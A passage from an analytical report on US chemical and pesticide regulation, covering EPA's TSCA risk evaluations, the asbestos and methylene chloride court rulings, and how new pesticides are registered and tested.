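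The three-year limit also pushes EPA toward well-studied chemicals. Animal studies can take nearly as long as the evaluation, so an official who designates an untested chemical risks having no data to evaluate when the deadline arrives.

There is good reason to start with known hazards. Risk evaluations serve a partly legal purpose, because EPA needs a finding before it can use its main power to restrict an existing chemical. An evaluation of trichloroethylene may tell toxicologists little new and still be worth doing if it leads to restrictions that protect workers. Morone and Woodhouse's advice to attack the clearly worse risks first also supports this choice.

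The results also suggest that EPA has wasted little effort on harmless chemicals. Judging by the restrictions it has issued, proposed or still owes, at least 21 of its 22 finished evaluations found an unreasonable risk. Many chemicals lower on the list probably present unreasonable risks too, since EPA would be clearing more chemicals if it had begun to run out of dangerous ones. It will not reach most of these lower-ranked chemicals for decades.

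Pigment Violet 29 is one of those 21. EPA found in 2022 that it presented an unreasonable risk, partly because the agency had stopped assuming that workers always wore protective equipment. The finding is a reason to evaluate more of the thousands of other poorly studied chemicals, although one case is very weak evidence about the rest.

EPA did not do that when it designated its next five chemicals in December 2024. They included vinyl chloride, the carcinogen the agency had cited to Congress in 1975 as a reason to pass TSCA.

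The ranking found chemicals that were both harmful and well studied. Nobody can say whether they were the worst, because that would require a comparison with chemicals that lack data. EPA could learn more by reserving two or three of the twenty places for widely used chemicals with little data, and ordering tests on them a few years before it designates them.

### The dispute over the first ten evaluations

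Selecting a dangerous chemical for evaluation helps only if the evaluation accurately assesses its risks. Rayasam, Koman and colleagues (2022) compared the first ten evaluations with good scientific practice in *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation* and concluded that EPA had systematically underestimated the risks.

In eight of the ten, EPA left out at least three routes of exposure, such as outdoor air or drinking water, because other environmental laws covered them. Those laws did not always limit the exposure. EPA left outdoor air out of its 2020 evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane, but did not list the solvent as a hazardous air pollutant until January 2022. It also left drinking water out of its evaluation of 1,4-dioxane, another solvent, which had no national drinking-water limit. Almost 30 million Americans were getting water that exceeded a reference level of 0.35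 micrograms of 1,4-dioxane per litre.

EPA also left out some uses. Its first evaluation of asbestos covered current uses but not the asbestos already in buildings and car brakes. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that the agency could not exclude such "legacy" uses, and EPA put them into a second evaluation.

Rayasam and colleagues also objected that EPA usually assessed each exposure separately. A factory worker may breathe in 1,4-dioxane, get it on the skin, use a shampoo that contains it and drink contaminated water at home. If each exposure gives the worker 40% of the highest safe dose, each passes when assessed alone, but together they come to 160%. EPA worried that adding exposures would overestimate the risk. That can happen if assessors assume that everybody gets the highest dose from every source, but leaving out the sum underestimates the risk to a worker exposed in all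 four ways.

EPA also did poorly at first in its duty to protect vulnerable groups. In 2019 Koman and colleagues found that in its plans for eight of the ten evaluations, EPA did not identify pregnant women, children or people living near factories as being at special risk. One of the eight was for trichloroethylene, even though EPA's own earlier assessment had found that harm to the developing fetus was among the effects that occur at the lowest doses.

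EPA had conceded some of these points before the 2022 critique appeared. In June 2021, under a new administration, it said it would re-examine air and water exposures for some of the ten chemicals and would no longer assume that workers always had and used protective equipment. It finished the second asbestos evaluation and a supplement on 1,4-dioxane in November 2024. In December 2025 it completed evaluations of five phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastics, and included an analysis of their combined risk.

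Industry representatives told GAO that the 2021 changes went too far. They said EPA was ignoring the protection that other federal laws provided, making incorrect assumptions about workplaces, and acting without enough industrial hygiene specialists. EPA did have few such specialists, and said it was hiring more. The representatives' reliance on workplace law is less convincing, because OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, acknowledges that many of its exposure limits are outdated and inadequate, and its standards do not cover the self-employed.

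But EPA officials told GAO that reopening the first ten evaluations to make them more thorough contributed to missed deadlines for restricting the chemicals. The extra work is easiest to justify when a missing exposure would call for a different restriction. Gloves and ventilation in a factory don't protect people whose drinking water contains 1,4-dioxane, so EPA needed to study the water. For a solvent that EPA was going to ban anyway, studying more exposures would mostly have delayed the ban.

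### New rules and stalled bills

EPA's procedures for these evaluations are in its framework rule, which it issued in 2017. It revised the rule in 2024, citing the wording of the statute, court decisions and its own experience. In September 2025 it proposed to undo or change parts of that revision. EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025) describes the proposal's aims as following the best reading of the law and ensuring that the rule does not delay evaluations.

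Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, a law firm's analysis, says the proposal would let EPA leave out particular uses, as well as exposures that are unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. It would also end the practice of judging a chemical as a whole, which matters most when EPA writes restrictions. Courts have also begun to rule on restrictions, including in the methylene chloride case that Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, dates to September 15, 2026.

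Narrower evaluations would probably be quicker, which matters for health because so many chemicals are waiting. But it is hard to know which exposures to leave out. Although some are plainly trivial, others seem so only because nobody has measured them, and EPA would be dismissing those before doing the work that could show whether they matter.

Repeatedly rewriting the rule also wastes time. A six-year evaluation outlasts the presidential term in which it began, so staff can start under one set of rules and finish under another. EPA had planned to issue the new rule in April 2026 but had not done so by late June. A challenge to the 2024 version was still on hold in court, and the new one may bring further lawsuits.

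Republicans in Congress wanted to change the statute itself. Early in 2026, committees in both chambers circulated drafts that combined a renewal of EPA's fees with wider changes to TSCA. Beveridge & Diamond describe the Democrats' response as "chilly". In April, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska introduced a separate bill, the Sound Science Act. It would give EPA more to do in each evaluation, revise the testing requirements, promote consistency with OSHA's standards and expand review by the courts, but it would not renew the fees. More duties without more money would slow an agency that already misses almost every deadline, whether or not they improved its science.

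In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates wrote to the Senate environment committee to oppose weakening TSCA. The group, Project TENDR, works on chemicals that may harm children's developing brains. According to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026), they were concerned that Congress was sidelining scientists and health experts, to the detriment of children.

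With elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments. On September 2, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended EPA's power to collect fees only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees because they raise revenue, but will probably not make substantive changes to the law.

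The Republican drafts have poor prospects in the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027. But the administration can narrow the evaluations without Congress by finishing its own rule.

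## What it takes to restrict a chemical found harmful

After EPA finds that a solvent poses an unreasonable risk, it still has to write a rule restricting the solvent and then defend the rule in court. In 1991, and again in September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out an EPA rule on a chemical long known to be dangerous. Congress had changed the legal standard between the two rulings, but some of the same disputes came up in both cases.

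### Four things to prove

Section 6 of the 1976 Act offered EPA a range of remedies, from a warning label to a total ban. Before using any of them, as Wilson and Schwarzman explain, the agency needed substantial evidence on four points:

- The chemical presented an unreasonable risk, or would do so.
- The benefits of restricting it outweighed both the cost to industry and the lost value of the product.
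- EPA had chosen the least burdensome way of dealing with the risk.
- No other law could deal with the risk adequately.

Courts normally uphold a federal regulation unless it is "arbitrary and capricious", a test that leaves an agency's experts plenty of room for judgment. TSCA required judges to strike down a rule that lacked substantial evidence in the record as a whole, which encouraged them to examine EPA's figures much more closely. Companies could also demand hearings and cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts.

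Each of these requirements is reasonable, since banning a useful product can do harm, but together they called for an enormous amount of analysis. The Act listed seven kinds of remedy, so a chemical with thirty uses had 210 combinations of use and remedy to consider. Much of the evidence belonged to companies that had little reason to help.

By 2009 EPA had partly regulated five chemicals or classes of chemicals under these powers: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons, dioxins, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Congress itself had ordered the action on PCBs. The total was only nine by 2011, even by a more generous count.

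### Ten years on asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that manufacturers put in brakes, insulation, roofing and cement pipe. By the 1960s scientists broadly agreed that it caused lung cancer, mesothelioma and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. EPA chose it as the test case for section 6, reasoning that if the law could work for any chemical, it would work for this one.

EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule on asbestos, proposed a ban in 1986 and issued it in July 1989. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used EPA's internal files to show that the delay came mainly from the White House budget office, which held up the ban after heavy lobbying by the asbestos industry. Critics of TSCA often described the period as a decade of scientific and economic analysis.

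The budget office argued that TSCA existed only to fill gaps in other laws, so EPA should hand asbestos over to OSHA. It also wanted EPA to analyse each of about thirty uses separately, including the possibility that cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often. It wanted EPA to put a dollar value on the lives saved, then discount future benefits by 10% a year. At that rate, preventing a death thirty years from now counts for about 6% as much as preventing one today. Asbestos cancers appear so long after exposure that discounting would have removed most of the ban's calculated benefit.

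EPA's toxics staff objected on principle to putting a dollar value on a life. They counted only harms that already had a price, such as hospital bills and lost wages, so the ban appeared to cost $2.3 billion more than it was worth. The budget office compared this unfavourably with EPA's rule on lead in petrol, which showed a net benefit of $34.7 billion. But according to Rothschild, the lead rule passed the cost-benefit test only because motorists would save money on car maintenance. The budget office gave way after Representative John Dingell began investigating its interference.

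According to Wecker's *A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis* (1994), the final rule covered about 94% of asbestos products. It would have ended the manufacture and import of asbestos flooring, roofing felt and clothing in 1990, many brake parts in 1993, and most remaining building and car products in 1996. A company could apply for an exemption if it showed that its product posed no unreasonable risk and that it had tried in good faith to find a substitute.

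### Why the court overturned the ban

Asbestos companies called the rule a "death penalty" and sued. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), Judge Jerry Smith and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit overturned most of it. Nakayama's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1992) defends the decision and sets out the estimates from EPA's own analysis that troubled the judges most.

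| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The court did not believe Congress would have thought such spending reasonable. It added in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than a dozen Americans over the same thirteen years, about twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save.

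The judges also objected that EPA had compared a total ban only with leaving asbestos unregulated. If stricter workplace controls would have saved five of the seven lives in the table for $20 million, a $200 million ban would have saved two more lives for an extra $180 million. EPA could not have known this without studying the controls. EPA replied that no level of exposure was known to be safe and that labels or workplace rules could not protect people throughout a product's life, from the factory to the demolition site.

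The court also found that EPA had paid too little attention to what would replace asbestos. One substitute for asbestos-cement pipe was PVC, which is made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride. The industry had presented credible evidence that non-asbestos brake pads would work less well in cars designed for asbestos ones. EPA said that the ban had further benefits it could not quantify, but the court held that such benefits could decide only a close case. It also faulted the agency for relying on exposure estimates that companies had no chance to comment on, and for limiting cross-examination.

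The court's reasoning has considerable merit. Nakayama cites research in which the cheapest rules on air pollutants saved a life for about $1 million. At that price, $200 million would have saved 200 people instead of seven. Nakayama also suggests a ceiling on the cost per life saved. The American economy produced roughly $50 million of goods and services for each occupational death, though estimates ranged from $24 million to $500 million. A rule that costs more than this per life saved might therefore kill more people than it saves, if people have to do extra work to pay for it.

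Rothschild replies that the benefits looked small because EPA had counted so few of them. EPA left out cancers other than lung cancer and mesothelioma, which would have added at least 10 to 20% to the deaths. It left out many maintenance workers and assumed, against the judgment of many of its own experts, that protective equipment would reduce exposure. It also ignored city residents, who faced an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. For about 175 million urban residents, that comes to 1,750 deaths, compared with the 2,279 worker deaths EPA did count.

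The ban as a whole looks much better on these numbers. If the $2.3 billion and the 2,279 deaths come from the same draft, the net cost was about $1 million per life, or less than $600,000 if city residents are included. Both figures predate the final rule, and new workplace standards and falling use of asbestos later reduced what a ban could achieve.

But they don't justify the ban on pipe. EPA would have needed to find more than forty times as many deaths to bring the cost down to $1 million a life. The longer period of analysis that Rothschild recommends would have helped, but probably not enough. The court had good reason to reject the bans on pipe and shingles, given the evidence EPA presented. If the court made a mistake, it was to require so much information about substitutes when so few chemicals had been tested. The less anyone knows about a substitute, the harder it is for EPA to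 show that switching is safe, so a known carcinogen can stay in use because too little is known about the alternatives.

### After the asbestos ruling

A few of the bans survived, covering flooring felt, four kinds of paper and board, and any new use of asbestos. A month later the court clarified that these bans applied only to products that nobody was making, importing or processing on July 12, 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

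Wecker thought the overturned ban might still have had much of its intended effect, because it encouraged manufacturers to switch to substitutes. American consumption of asbestos had been falling steeply since the early 1970s, as companies anticipated a ban and faced lawsuits from sick workers.

The ruling may have mattered more for other chemicals. EPA officials told GAO that the agency would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban under section 6, and it attempted none in the 25 years before the 2016 reform. Even a well-chosen test therefore had little chance of changing a decision.

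Officials blamed the statute and the court, but Rothschild blames politics inside and outside the agency, and argues that EPA could have reissued the ban with a better count of its benefits. The court had sent the rule back for further work, so EPA was free to try. But it would have risked a second defeat, which would have taken more years of staff time away from other chemicals.

### What Congress removed in 2016 and what it kept

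The reform removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome remedy. It also replaced the hearings and cross-examination with the ordinary procedure for federal rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers written comments. EPA no longer considers costs when it determines risk, but it still has to consider them when it chooses the restrictions.

Much of the old standard remains. EPA still has to show that the risk is unreasonable, and a court can still strike down a rule that lacks substantial evidence. The law also left open how far EPA should defer to OSHA and other agencies, the question that had stalled the asbestos rule in the 1980s.

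Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad bargain when they accepted limits on state chemical laws, largely in return for removing costs from the finding of risk. The asbestos ban had run into trouble over which exposures to count, which people to include and whether to assume that workers wear protective equipment, and a risk evaluation requires the same choices. This argument slightly understates the value of the reform, because a court can no longer reject a finding of unreasonable risk on the ground that each life would cost $43 million to save. But Rothschild was right to expect more trouble over protective equipment.

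### The methylene chloride rule

Methylene chloride is a solvent used to strip paint and degrease metal. In June 2020, EPA completed an evaluation of 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. In May 2024, EPA banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13, all commercial or industrial, under strict controls.

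For those 13 uses, EPA limited the solvent in the air workers breathe to an average of 2 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours, compared with OSHA's limit of 25 ppm. EPA also set a limit of 16 ppm over fifteen minutes, compared with OSHA's 125 ppm.

The American Chemistry Council, East Fork Enterprises and a Texas paint company challenged EPA's methylene chloride rule, as did the Sierra Club, in the first court test of a restriction written under the 2016 amendments. Lotshaw (2024) reports in *Trade Group, Enviros Clash Over EPA Methylene Chloride Rule* that the industry council said EPA had no valid reason to ban most uses, while the Sierra Club said the rule did not go far enough.

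In May 2025, EPA told the court that it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not defend them at oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The judges questioned those positions anyway when they heard the case in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

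On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court unanimously ruled for industry and rejected the Sierra Club's petition. It struck down both the rule and the finding of risk behind it because of errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence, and sent the matter back to EPA.

*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) describes three main objections. EPA had made one finding for the whole chemical when the law required a finding for each use. It had assumed, without enough evidence, that workers wore no protective equipment. And it had not shown that such strict bans and exposure limits were necessary to remove the unreasonable risk.

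The outcome can depend on whether EPA assumes that workers wear protective equipment. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 15 ppm of methylene chloride. A worker without a respirator breathes more than seven times EPA's limit. A respirator that removes 90% of the solvent reduces the exposure to 1.5 ppm, which is within the limit. The court thought that EPA's assumption conflicted with OSHA's standards and with EPA's past practice.

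EPA's worry was reasonable, since some employers ignore the standards. But assuming that nobody wears a respirator is as hard to defend as assuming that everybody does. A survey of how many workers wear one that fits would be better evidence than either assumption. EPA had made the opposite assumption in the asbestos case, which reduced the number of lives the ban seemed to save, so its guesses about equipment have weakened its position in both cases.

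OSHA's 25 ppm limit is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because OSHA has doubts about its own limits and works under a different statute. A court can fairly ask EPA to explain why it needs a limit more than twelve times stricter, but the gap alone does not show that EPA's limit is wrong.

The requirement to show that strict controls are necessary also brings back part of the least-burdensome rule that Congress removed. To prove that a ban is necessary, EPA must again explain why respirators or ventilation would not be enough. But it now has to compare remedies by how much risk they leave, so it should not choose a cheap remedy that leaves an unreasonable risk.

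Bergeson expects the ruling to affect other chemicals, because the court also criticized EPA's methods of assessing risk and said the agency could not dismiss information in the record without a robust justification. The judges confirmed that substantial evidence is a stricter test than the one applied to most federal rules. EPA had argued in the asbestos case that the two tests were practically the same, and lost on that point too.

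### One finding for the chemical, or one for each use

The legal argument for judging each use separately is that TSCA tells EPA to evaluate a chemical under its "conditions of use". The practical argument is that if a solvent is dangerous in a spray but harmless inside sealed equipment, banning the sealed use protects nobody and may lead the factory to switch to something worse.

A single risk finding for a whole chemical makes more sense when the same people encounter the chemical in several ways, as with 1,4-dioxane, because exposures that are each acceptable alone can be unsafe together. In a brief published by the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2025), states supporting the rule argued that EPA had properly considered the risks of methylene chloride as a whole. These states had an interest in the outcome, because preemption can stop them from restricting a use that EPA has cleared,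 leaving it unrestricted.

EPA could account for combined exposure in use-by-use findings by adding a person's other exposures before judging each use. This would take longer, but it would answer the best argument for a whole-chemical finding without banning uses that add almost nothing to the risk.

For methylene chloride, the choice between the two approaches probably matters less than the dispute over protective equipment. In 2020, before EPA announced that it would stop assuming that workers always wore protection, its evaluation judged the 53 uses one at a time and still found an unreasonable risk in 47. If EPA can support those findings again, it can restrict nearly all the uses covered by the 2024 rule. Defending 40 bans will be harder, because EPA will have to show that milder controls would leave too much risk.

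### The other rules from 2024

EPA also restricted chrysotile, the main commercial form of asbestos, in 2024, 35 years after its first attempt. A legal challenge to the rule was still before the Fifth Circuit in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. EPA's 2020 evaluation found unreasonable risk in 16 of 32 uses, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Asbestos Tug of War*, so the agency at least has findings for individual uses. In November 2024, EPA found that asbestos already in buildings and older products also poses an unreasonable risk.

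A third rule banned all consumer uses and many commercial and industrial uses of perchloroethylene, another degreasing solvent. The Fifth Circuit paused the lawsuit over the rule in December 2025 because EPA wanted to revise parts of it, including a workplace limit of 0.14 ppm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025).

Jones could not identify any formal step EPA had taken on methylene chloride as of November 17, 2026. The agency's current leaders have little reason to fight the ruling on whole-chemical findings, because they had already proposed to abandon such findings. EPA began evaluating the solvent in December 2016, and nearly ten years later companies do not have to comply with any of the bans or exposure limits in the 2024 rule. Workplaces covered by OSHA still have to meet OSHA's limit of 25 ppm.

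## How a new pesticide is registered

A company normally can't sell a new pesticide until EPA registers it, and EPA explains that the applicant must submit or cite the supporting studies. By contrast, companies could keep selling methylene chloride for many uses while EPA and the courts argued over the evidence.

Suppose a company has an insecticide that kills caterpillars in apple orchards. It will have rejected many other compounds first. According to Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (2026), companies screen roughly 140,000 compounds for every active ingredient they register. The active ingredient is the part of a product that kills the pest.

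### Trials in the orchard

The company begins with laboratory tests and trials on small plots. It generally needs no permit for trials on up to ten acres of land, provided nobody eats the treated crop. For larger trials it needs an experimental use permit, which lets it ship and spray a limited amount of an unregistered pesticide to collect data. FIFRA gives EPA 120 days to decide on a permit application. If growers want to sell a treated food crop, EPA must first set a temporary limit on the pesticide residue in it.

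In residue trials, growers spray the trees as heavily and as close to harvest as the proposed label would allow, and chemists measure what remains on the fruit. Other studies track the insecticide in soil and water. EPA therefore has exposure measurements before sales begin, whereas for a new industrial solvent it relies heavily on the manufacturer's forecasts.

### The studies and their cost

EPA first set out its data requirements in a regulation in 1984 and revised those for conventional pesticides in 2007. The requirements depend on how the pesticide will be used. A pesticide for food crops may need more than 100 studies, while one for indoor use on surfaces that never touch food needs far fewer. EPA's *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration* describes tiered testing for wildlife, with field studies only if early laboratory results are worrying or too weak to support a prediction.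 EPA can waive a study if the company gives a sound scientific reason.

EPA (2026) publishes an average cost for each study, adjusted to 2025 prices. The table gives the costs of some studies that a food pesticide may need.

| Study | What it looks for | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acute oral toxicity, rat | Harm from a single dose | $5,700 |
| Bacterial mutation test | Genetic damage | $7,600 |
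| Crop field trials | Residue on the harvested crop | $119,200 |
| 90-day feeding study, rodents | Harm from repeated doses | $225,100 |
| Bird reproduction | Fewer eggs or surviving chicks | $274,300 |
| Reproduction over several generations, rat | Harm to fertility and offspring | $560,400 |
| Developmental neurotoxicity | Harm to the developing brain | $1,000,900 |
| Carcinogenicity, rat and mouse | Tumours over most of a lifetime | $2,300,400 |

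The bacterial test costs about one three-hundredth as much as the cancer studies, yet few notices for new industrial chemicals included one.

EPA's *Estimating the Data Generation Costs for Registration*, which is older and undated, estimated the average cost at $9.9 million for a pesticide used on outdoor food or feed crops. EPA's economists counted the full price of every required study and half the price of every conditional study, assuming companies would have to do conditional studies half the time.

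The industry quotes much larger sums. Food Industry Network's *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process* reports on a 2026 study for CropLife International, a trade association, which found that bringing a new pesticide to market took 11.4 years and cost $307 million in 2020–2023. In 2014–2019, it took 12.3 years and, according to AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*, cost $301 million. So the process has become faster and, unless the figures were already adjusted for inflation, cheaper in real terms.

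Even if the cost of the American studies has doubled since EPA calculated it at $9.9 million, they would account for less than 7% of the $307 million cost of a new pesticide. Much of the rest pays for finding and developing the product, including candidates that fail. Required testing is a burden, especially for a small firm or a pesticide for a minor crop, but it doesn't explain most of that cost.

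The review takes a few of those 11.4 years. The U.S. Code (2022) gives EPA 36 months to decide on a new active ingredient for food crops and sets the applicant's fee at $1,079,356. In *EPA Registration Delays*, CropLife America, which represents the American pesticide industry, complains that EPA has missed its deadlines on many products by more than two years. These delays cost a company money because its patent keeps running while it waits.

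### Two standards for one pesticide

EPA's scientists use the studies to estimate the risks to wildlife and to people who eat the apples, drink the local water or spray the trees. They then compare the risks with two legal standards.

Under FIFRA, the pesticide must not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which include harm to people. EPA weighs these effects against the pesticide's benefits. Suppose the insecticide saves growers $40 million a year but irritates some workers' skin. EPA may register it if precautions such as gloves reduce the harm enough that the benefits outweigh it.

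The standard for food is stricter. Since 1996, EPA has had to find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" before it allows a residue, and EPA's *About Pesticide Registration* confirms that the agency does not consider benefits in that decision, so the $40 million can't justify a residue that might harm a child. EPA has to add up the child's exposure from food, drinking water and products used around the home, and consider other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The 1996 law also exempted pesticide residues from the 1958 ban on carcinogenic food additives.

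The food standard does not cover exposure at work. A farm worker who breathes the insecticide all season is therefore protected by FIFRA's balancing test, which is weaker than the standard for someone who eats one of the apples. This difference seems to have no health justification, since the worker's dose is usually much larger.

EPA turns its conclusions into instructions on the label. It might limit growers to three sprays a season, require respirators, and keep workers out of the orchard for two days after spraying. Ignoring these instructions violates federal law, so EPA has a better legal basis for assuming that people wear protective equipment than it had with methylene chloride, although the requirement doesn't guarantee that they wear it.

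### A safe dose for a child

To calculate how much of the insecticide a child can safely swallow, toxicologists start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. Suppose this is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divide it by the same two factors of 10 that assessors use for industrial chemicals, one for species and one for human variation, and by a third 10 to protect children:

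10 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day

For a child who weighs 15 kilograms, the limit is 0.15 milligrams a day.

The starting dose is uncertain. If the laboratory tested only 10 and 100 milligrams, and only the higher dose caused harm, the harm could begin anywhere between them. A test on a small group of animals can also miss an effect. When a dose harms 5% of rats, a group of 20 will show no harm about 36% of the time.

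The tenfold factor for species differences rests partly on biology. Small animals generally break down and excrete chemicals faster for their weight than people do. Scaling by metabolic rate from a 250-gram rat to a 70-kilogram adult accounts for a factor of about four. The rest allows for the possibility that the same concentration may damage human organs more easily.

The factor for human variation allows for differences in age, health and the enzymes that break down poisons. Laboratory rats are far more alike than people, so a rat study shows little about these differences. Toxicologists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954, more as a sensible rule of thumb than as a measurement.

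The factor for children comes from the 1996 law. It covers the possibility that a developing body is unusually vulnerable in ways the studies have missed. EPA can use a smaller factor if reliable data show that children would still be safe, and it has done so for many pesticides. Without the factor for children, the limit for this child would be 1.5 milligrams.

This gives companies a reason to test. A developmental neurotoxicity study costs about $1 million, but a reassuring result could help raise the permitted dose tenfold and allow the pesticide to be used on more crops. A company can lose sales if data are missing, unlike under TSCA's pre-2016 rules for new industrial chemicals.

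The calculation assumes that some dose is harmless. For carcinogens that damage genes, regulators usually assume that even a tiny dose carries some risk, and estimate how many extra cancers it would cause.

EPA then checks the proposed tolerance, the legal limit on the residue in a food. Suppose the field trials support a tolerance of 1 milligram per kilogram of apples. A child who eats 100 grams of apples a day could take in 0.1 milligrams. If residues on pears and in drinking water add 0.06 milligrams, the total is 0.16 milligrams, which exceeds the child's daily limit. The company might have to drop the use on pears, or propose fewer sprays and show that they leave less residue.

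### Sales before the data are complete

Under FIFRA, EPA can grant a conditional registration while some data are missing. For a new active ingredient, it may do this only if the company has not had time to produce the data, use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm, and the use is in the public interest. Conditional registration is reasonable when EPA adds a new requirement near the end of a review, since a useful product might otherwise wait years for one study.

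Conditional registration works only if EPA makes sure that companies submit the missing studies. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) reported that nobody could say how many conditional registrations EPA had granted. EPA's database did not let officials change a registration to unconditional after the company had met the conditions, and staff had classified products as conditional when they only needed a new label. The following year, according to AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014), EPA published a list of active ingredients first registered conditionally since fiscal year 2000, and the vast majority of companies had submitted their data. This suggests that EPA's record-keeping was a bigger problem than companies failing to submit data.

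A pesticide can do a lot of damage before a late study arrives. NRDC's *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* includes the case of clothianidin, an insecticide that farmers apply to seeds. EPA registered it conditionally in 2003 and asked for a field study of its effects on honeybees. The agency first accepted the company's study, then downgraded it in 2010 because of flaws. By then farmers had been using clothianidin for years. EPA could avoid this by making conditional registrations expire unless adequate data arrive, much as its consent orders for the two semiconductor chemicals require production to stop.

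In an emergency, EPA can also let a state or federal agency use an unregistered pesticide, or a registered one on a new crop. Some exemption is necessary because an invasive insect can destroy a harvest long before a company finishes a cancer study. But the same emergency can recur every year. In 2015 a federal appeals court threw out the registration of sulfoxaflor, another insecticide, because EPA had too little evidence about its effects on bees. EPA registered it again in 2016, but not for cotton or sorghum, and repeatedly granted emergency exemptions for both crops until it registered those uses in 2019. A use that continues for several years is routine farming and ought to meet the normal standard.

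### The product in the bottle

Farmers usually spray a formulation, which contains the active ingredient and may also contain solvents, preservatives and surfactants that help it stick to leaves or soak into them. Companies test formulations mainly for the effects of a single or brief exposure, such as poisoning, eye damage and skin allergy, and EPA waives some of these tests. Companies normally run the long-term studies, including those for cancer, on the active ingredient alone.

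These studies can miss harm from the other ingredients, or from a surfactant that carries more of the active ingredient through the skin. For example, some surfactants in older glyphosate weedkillers are more toxic to aquatic animals than glyphosate.

Testing every formulation for cancer would be a poor use of money. At $2.3 million each, testing the roughly 16,000 products on the market in 2013 would cost about $37 billion, and many of them are nearly identical. EPA would learn more per dollar by requiring long-term tests of the most widely used additives and a few of the best-selling mixtures.

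### When the applicant pays the laboratory

CropLife America argues in a leaflet for state legislators that applicants, rather than taxpayers, should pay for the studies. This is fair, since the company will earn the profits. But it also means the company usually chooses the laboratory, and a laboratory that keeps finding tumours may worry about losing customers.

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories of Northbrook, Illinois, was one of the largest commercial toxicology laboratories in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of its rat study of an arthritis drug. Investigators learned that in a room staff called "the Swamp", a faulty watering system had soaked the rodents and many animals had died. Staff had replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. In their notes they wrote "TBD" for "too badly decomposed".

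Companies had used the laboratory's results to support many pesticides already on sale. American and Canadian regulators audited the studies and judged most of them invalid, and manufacturers had to replace many. In 1983 a federal jury in Chicago convicted three former laboratory officials of fraud over tests of the arthritis drug, two pesticides and triclocarban, the antibacterial soap ingredient.

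FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, and EPA issued its own in 1983. A laboratory must write down its plan before a study starts, put one scientist in charge, have a separate unit check the work, and keep the raw data and specimens. Each study a company submits must include a statement that it followed the rules or an explanation of where it did not, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Format of data submissions*. Companies must also flag certain bad results. If a new study of the apple insecticide found harm at 10 milligrams and none at 5, the company would have to flag it, and the child's limit would probably fall by half.

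These rules make it much harder to fabricate data on test animals, but they can't ensure that researchers ask the right question or that EPA interprets the results well. Until at least the early 2010s, EPA rarely used the results of its laboratory inspections when it first registered a pesticide. Independent research is a useful check, although EPA says that many published papers lack the detail it needs to verify them.

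EPA could collect the testing fee from the manufacturer and choose the laboratory. Taxpayers would pay no more for the tests, and the laboratory would have less reason to please the manufacturer.

EPA can also draw a disputed conclusion from honest data. In April 2025 it proposed to register cyclobutrifluram, a new ingredient that kills fungi and nematode worms, after classifying it as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The Center for Food Safety (2026), a campaign group, objects that EPA discounted two rodent studies in which tumours became more common as the dose rose. In the past, if EPA was wrong in such a case, a court might have corrected the mistake indirectly by making the manufacturer pay for failing to warn users.

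### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. He sued Roundup's manufacturer, Monsanto, in Missouri for failing to warn him, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning because it had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer.

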